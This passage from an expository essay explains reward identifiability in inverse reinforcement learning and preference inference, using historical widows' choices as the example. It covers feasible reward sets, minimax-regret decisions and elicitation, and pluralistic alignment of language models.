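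Andrew Ng and colleagues described the general pattern, called potential shaping, in 1999. Take any reward function r(s, a), where s is the situation and a the action, and replace it with

r(s, a) + β × h(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation, β is the weight on the following year (0.5 here) and h gives each situation any number at all. Setting h to 2 for the house and 0 for the cottage turns the residence reward into the arrival reward. For example, the reward for staying in the house becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0. Over several years the added terms cancel, because what one year adds for the next situation, the next year subtracts. Only −h for the starting situation remains. Her total changes by the same amount whatever she does, so her best choices stay the same.

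Rawat and Rust point out that rewards related in this way can predict different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose a new law sends back any widow who moves in on her own and gives the house to those who wait a year in the cottage. A widow with the residence reward would wait, while one with the arrival reward would keep moving in and being sent back for the rest of her life, because she is rewarded each time she arrives.

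Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that reward learning often has an identification problem, in which several reward functions fit the data equally well even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a common class of reward functions, the squared error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they weight errors by how sharply the data can detect them, so the result does not help choose between rewards that produce the same behaviour.

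The ambiguity is harmless for questions that have the same answer under every reward in the set. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a standard model in which people usually but not always choose the better option. They show that behaviour then determines the difference in value between two ways of acting, even though it doesn't determine the reward. In the example, moving to the house now is worth 0.5 more than waiting a year under both reward functions. But the better starting point depends on the reward function. A widow with the residence reward is better off starting in the house (2 against 1), and one with the arrival reward in the cottage (1 against 0). A court could therefore learn from her conduct that she gains by moving, but not whether she would have been better off if it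 had given her the house at the outset.

All of this assumes the observer knows how she weighs the future. Many people weigh it less consistently than she does. They may prefer £10 today to £11 tomorrow, but £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that for such people a modified form of potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous, even if the observer knows exactly how they plan.

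### Wants and mistakes

An observer rarely knows how people plan, which makes the ambiguity much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer can infer only the combination from behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

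Suppose a widow hands her house to her son. She may want him to have it and be acting sensibly, she may want to keep it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preferences and be acting from habit. All three explanations fit her conduct perfectly. Watching her in other situations may not help, because we could also explain those choices by assuming that she always picks the option she wants least.

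An AI system that made no assumptions about how a person plans could hardly help her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever such a system does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest regret it could have. Similarly, a court that knew nothing about support for the widow's rule could do no better than a maximum regret of 0.5, which it would get by enforcing the rule in a randomly chosen half of cases.

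Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the perverse ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A realistic account of human biases needs a long program, but it takes only a few extra lines to turn a description of someone's behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards and always behaves that way. Given a program for the correct explanation, adding two minus signs produces one in which the person wants the opposite and fails to get it. The argument is only semi-formal, because length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. They therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

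People infer each other's wants every day, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about how others plan. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observation could establish them. The assumptions make the result less bleak, since they let us reject the idea that most widows did the opposite of what they wanted. But they do not settle the questions on which historians disagree, such as whether a particular widow's submission came from affection, habit or fear.

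### Compliance under threat

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows a person's environment but is unsure how she plans. Coercion is a related problem, but the theorem does not apply to it directly. A widow frightened by a threat may plan extremely well, and the observer may understand her planning but be wrong about her environment because nobody recorded the threat.

Suppose a lord charges widows £5 to keep the house. A widow who pays shows that keeping it was worth at least £5 to her, while one who gives it up shows only that it was worth no more than that. An observer who has never heard of the charge will assume that every widow who gave up the house preferred not to keep it.

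Suppose 20 of 100 widows kept their houses, and the observer knows that there were threats but not how severe they were. If all the pressure was to leave, the 20 presumably wanted to stay, but the other 80 may or may not have. So between 20% and 100% of the widows wanted to keep their houses, whereas a system that treats compliance as preference would report 20%. Resistance is much stronger evidence of preference than compliance is in such cases, though it can still mislead if some of the 20 stayed only because they had nowhere else to go.

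These bounds describe what the widows wanted at the time. If hardship had also led them to adapt their wants to what they could get, correcting for that requires a separate assumption.

### Choices that depend on presentation

People's choices can change with how options are presented. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies products that a seller displays, recommends, endorses or labels. It gives a way to tell from choices whether the presentation changed people's evaluations, and whether the choices still fit a model in which everyone maximises some utility. A utility that changes with the presentation can describe such behaviour, but anyone who wants to know a person's preferences still has to decide which presentation, if any, reveals them.

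Bounds can help when defaults influence choices, a problem that the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck took up in 2020. Suppose a manor court gives widows one of two forms at random. One form lets the widow keep the house unless she objects, and 70% keep it. The other gives the house to her son unless she asks to keep it, and 40% keep it. Assume that a default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, and that a widow who would make the same choice on either form prefers that choice. Then 40% of the widows would keep the house on either form, 30% would give it up on either form, and 30% follow the default. The last group's preferences are unknown, so the share of widows who preferred to keep the house is between 40% and 70%.

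Assuming that those who follow the default have the same preferences as the rest gives a single figure of 40/70, or 57%. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, and it is just as hard to check here. Dropping the assumption about defaults widens the set a great deal, because some widows might do the opposite of what the form suggests. As few as 10% might then keep the house on both forms and nobody might give it up on both, so the share who preferred to keep it could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

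Threats undermine the other assumption. A widow whose son would beat her for keeping the house will give it up on either form, so her consistency is not evidence of her preference. If all the pressure was towards giving up the house, the lower bound stays at 40% and the upper bound rises to 100%.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

A system can also make a limited assumption about how badly people act, without describing their biases in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for data from several people, none of whom need act optimally. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares ε_k, the most reward that the demonstrator's behaviour could lose compared with the best possible behaviour. The feasible reward set contains every reward function r for which

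best achievable reward under r − demonstrator k's reward under r ≤ ε_k

for every demonstrator. All of them must share one true reward function, and Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that they add up to 1.

To see how the set shrinks, suppose a house can go to the widow, the son or the parish, with non-negative rewards that add up to 1. One steward always gives houses to sons, and the analyst assumes that the reward of his choice is at most 0.2 below the best available. The widow's reward can then exceed the son's by at most 0.2, so the widow's reward lies between 0 and 0.6. Adding the records of a second steward, who always gives houses to widows and has the same assumed error limit, narrows that range to between 0.2 and 0.6. Adding twenty more stewards who always gave houses to sons, with the same limit, would not have narrowed it.

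Kim and colleagues prove that the set of reward functions never grows as demonstrators are added. It strictly shrinks if a new demonstrator spends enough time on combinations of situation and action missing from the existing data and has a small enough declared error. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is demanding. If the existing data cover 50 combinations and the newcomer spends 10% of his time on others, the condition requires his declared error to be below 0.1/50, or 0.002.

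They also prove two guarantees about how far the rewards in the set can be from rewards that make truly optimal behaviour best. The first guarantees a small mismatch if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared error. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires each badly wrong reward function to be ruled out by at least one person's behaviour.

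The set usually still contains many reward functions, including one that values everything equally and so explains any behaviour. The algorithm picks the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline that the analyst assumes is worse, such as acting at random. For small problems this is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. For larger ones, neural networks represent the rewards, and training penalises violations of the constraints.

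Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. They compared it with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method. That method fits a single reward function and tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The table shows how far optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

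| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more relevant to biased records because none of their demonstrators performs well. The feasible-set method learned nearly the right reward from twenty people who each knew one shortcut, while maximum entropy learned almost nothing more from all twenty than from one.

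A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model had to score a perfect answer higher than an answer with at most one mistake. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than giving every answer the same score, because it learned to favour the demonstrators' errors.

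In both experiments the researchers built the demonstrators and knew the correct behaviour. In practice, the analyst has to choose each ε_k, which is a sensitivity parameter much like Λ. If it is too small, the set can exclude the truth. Suppose the true rewards are 0.7 for the widow, 0.2 for the son and 0.1 for the parish. The steward who favours sons then falls 0.5 short, but an analyst who set his ε_k to 0.2 still reports that the widow's reward is at most 0.6. She could not detect this error from the data. Inconsistent bounds from different parishes can fail to overlap, but this set always contains the reward function that values everything equally, so it is never empty unless she adds further constraints. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right ε_k may be unknown and suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

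Using the method for norms would raise two more problems. Declaring ε for the propertied men means stating how far their practice fell short of a fair norm, which is what is in dispute. The rule for picking one reward function is also biased towards what the demonstrators did. In the example of the two stewards, with a baseline that assigns houses at random, the rule gives the parish a reward of zero because neither steward ever gave the parish a house. Joint ownership by husband and wife would also get a reward of zero if no court had ever allowed it.

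### Evidence that narrows the set

Seeing how the same person behaves in different environments is one of the most useful kinds of evidence. Under the law that rewards waiting, the widow's choice in a single year would show whether she has the residence reward or the arrival reward. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

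Comparing people who plan over different periods can also help distinguish between reward functions. A widow who expects to live one more year has no reason to move under the residence reward, because she wouldn't get to enjoy the house, but she would still move under the arrival reward. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers showed in 2024 that such differences can identify both the rewards and how much people care about the future.

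Another way is to fix the reward for one action in every situation. If the analyst assumes that waiting in the cottage and leaving the house are both worth 0, the residence reward is the only shaped version that remains. If she assumes instead that waiting and staying in the house are worth 0, only the arrival reward remains. Both assumptions fit the widow's behaviour perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for either. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong choice can lead to wrong predictions about new policies.

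For records of conduct, different manors can serve as different environments. If 65% of widows kept the house in a manor with no charges or threats, and widows elsewhere wanted the same things, the range of 20% to 100% would narrow to 65%. As in any comparison between parishes, the analyst would have to argue that the widows were comparable, since those who faced no threats may have differed in other ways. Even with more environments, the analyst can't determine what people want without assuming something about how they plan.

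### Acting on a set of rewards

A system may have to act while the evidence still fits more than one reward function for its user. Suppose the system is helping a widow choose between keeping the house and taking a room at her son's. From her past choices, it has inferred that the house is worth between 2 and 9 to her and the room between 4 and 6.

| Rule | What the system compares | House | Room | Choice |
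|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest value | 2 | 4 | Room |
| Minimax regret | Largest possible loss | 4 | 5 | House |
| 10th percentile | Value it is 90% sure to reach | 2.7 | 4.2 | Room |
| Centroid | Value at the centre of the set | 5.5 | 5 | House |

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, favour minimax regret. They argue that maximin is too conservative because it judges a plan by the worst possible reward function, even if every other plan would also do badly under that function. Minimax regret also guarantees that if the system keeps the widow in the house, no other choice could have been better for her by more than 4.

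The percentile rule is a form of risk-averse planning. It needs a probability distribution over rewards, so the table treats all values in each range as equally likely. Delage and Mannor applied the rule to uncertain rewards. Regan and Boutilier describe it as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but object that it gives no bound on how much the user could lose.

Kim and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Lazzati and Metelli that represents the feasible set by its reward centroid, the average point of the set, which is calculated directly from a formula. This gives a system one reward function to plan with, and the choice is less arbitrary than taking whichever one the software finds first. But the centroid, like a uniform prior, depends on the scale on which the analyst measures rewards, and a system that keeps only the centroid loses the information about how wrong it could be.

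Minimax regret is easy to calculate for two options but hard for long plans. Even ten situations with two actions in each allow 1,024 fixed plans. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with a short list of possible reward functions and finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret on that list. It then searches the whole set for the reward function that gives this plan the largest regret. If that regret is larger than the maximum on the list, the algorithm adds the reward function to the list and repeats the process. Otherwise, it stops. In their tests it needed few rounds, but each search took a lot of computation. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a more efficient method, which finds the plans that would be optimal for at least one reward function in the set.

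### Asking the question that most reduces regret

The system can also ask the widow about her preferences. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is above some level, because people find it very difficult to put exact numbers on what they want. The system can ask these questions without mentioning numbers. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 10. Asking whether the house is worth at least 5 is then the same as asking whether she would rather have the house for certain or toss a coin between the worst outcome and the best.

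In the example, the best question is whether the house is worth at least 5. If she says yes, the house is worth at least 5 and the room at most 6, so the regret from keeping her in the house is at most 1. If she says no, the house is worth at most 5 and the room at least 4, so the regret from choosing the room is at most 1. Either answer lowers the maximum regret from 4 to 1. The best single question about the room, whether it is worth at least 5.5, could leave a regret of 3.5. Regan and Boutilier report that choosing questions this way leads to near-optimal plans while much of the reward function remains unknown.

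Applying this to norms means choosing which documents to look for, since nobody can question a servant who died in 1650. A court deciding whether to enforce the widow's rule needs to know only whether a majority supported it, not the exact figure. If most of the unrecorded adults were women, a historian with time for one archive should look for evidence about those women first.

### Language models and the range of reasonable answers

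Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. A standard model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward for A minus the reward for B. If 60% of raters prefer A, d is 0.41. With one comparison from each rater, the same data could come from a population in which everyone leans slightly towards A or from one in which 60% would always choose A and 40% would always choose B.

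Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, criticises most earlier alignment research for assuming that everyone's preferences are alike. A pluralistic model might present the range of reasonable answers to a question, adapt to the values of a particular user, or give each answer as often as a population does. Researchers can measure these abilities separately. For example, they can count how many of the reasonable answers a model presents, or compare how often the model and the population give each answer. If 48% of a town supports a rule and a model speaks in favour of it 90% of the time, the two differ by 42 percentage points.

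Sorensen found that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them less pluralistic in three ways. The trained models were worse at adapting to subjective judgments, tended to repeat a few answers where many were valid, and matched human opinion less well. Models without this training did better in these respects but were poor at following instructions. Sorensen's alternative, Spectrum Tuning, trains models on more than 40 datasets in which people or processes give varied answers. It improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism.

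Sorensen also found that grouping people by values inferred from their own judgments predicted their other judgments far better than grouping them by demographics. This makes it harder to reconstruct the views of a town's unrecorded adults, because historians usually have only their demographics, such as how many were women or servants. A language model that imitates "a seventeenth-century servant" also starts from a demographic category, and what it adds comes from texts written mostly by other people.

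A range of current opinions also differs in kind from a set of reconstructed norms. If 48% of people support a rule and 52% oppose it, both opinions exist and a survey can count them. But if support for a past norm is only known to lie between 12% and 72%, one figure in that range is correct and the rest are wrong. A model that told some users 20% and others 60% would therefore have no distribution to match, even though its answers would look suitably varied. It would do better to give every user the whole range, along with the fair procedure and the assumptions behind it.

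Kim and colleagues, Regan and Boutilier, and Sorensen do not try to bound a historical norm, so their results can't show that an AI system would report such bounds correctly. Developers could test this by giving a system only the propertied men's opinions from a parish whose court questioned everyone. Suppose 40% of the adults were propertied men, and 25% of these men and 50% of the other adults endorsed the widow's rule. True support would be 40%, but the worst-case bounds from the men's opinions alone would be 10% to 70%. An answer of "35% to 45%" would contain the true figure, but the system could only have reached it by assuming something about the adults missing from its data. An evaluator would have to check whether the system stated that assumption, and whether the same assumption still gave correct ranges in parishes where women and servants disagreed more sharply with the propertied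 men.
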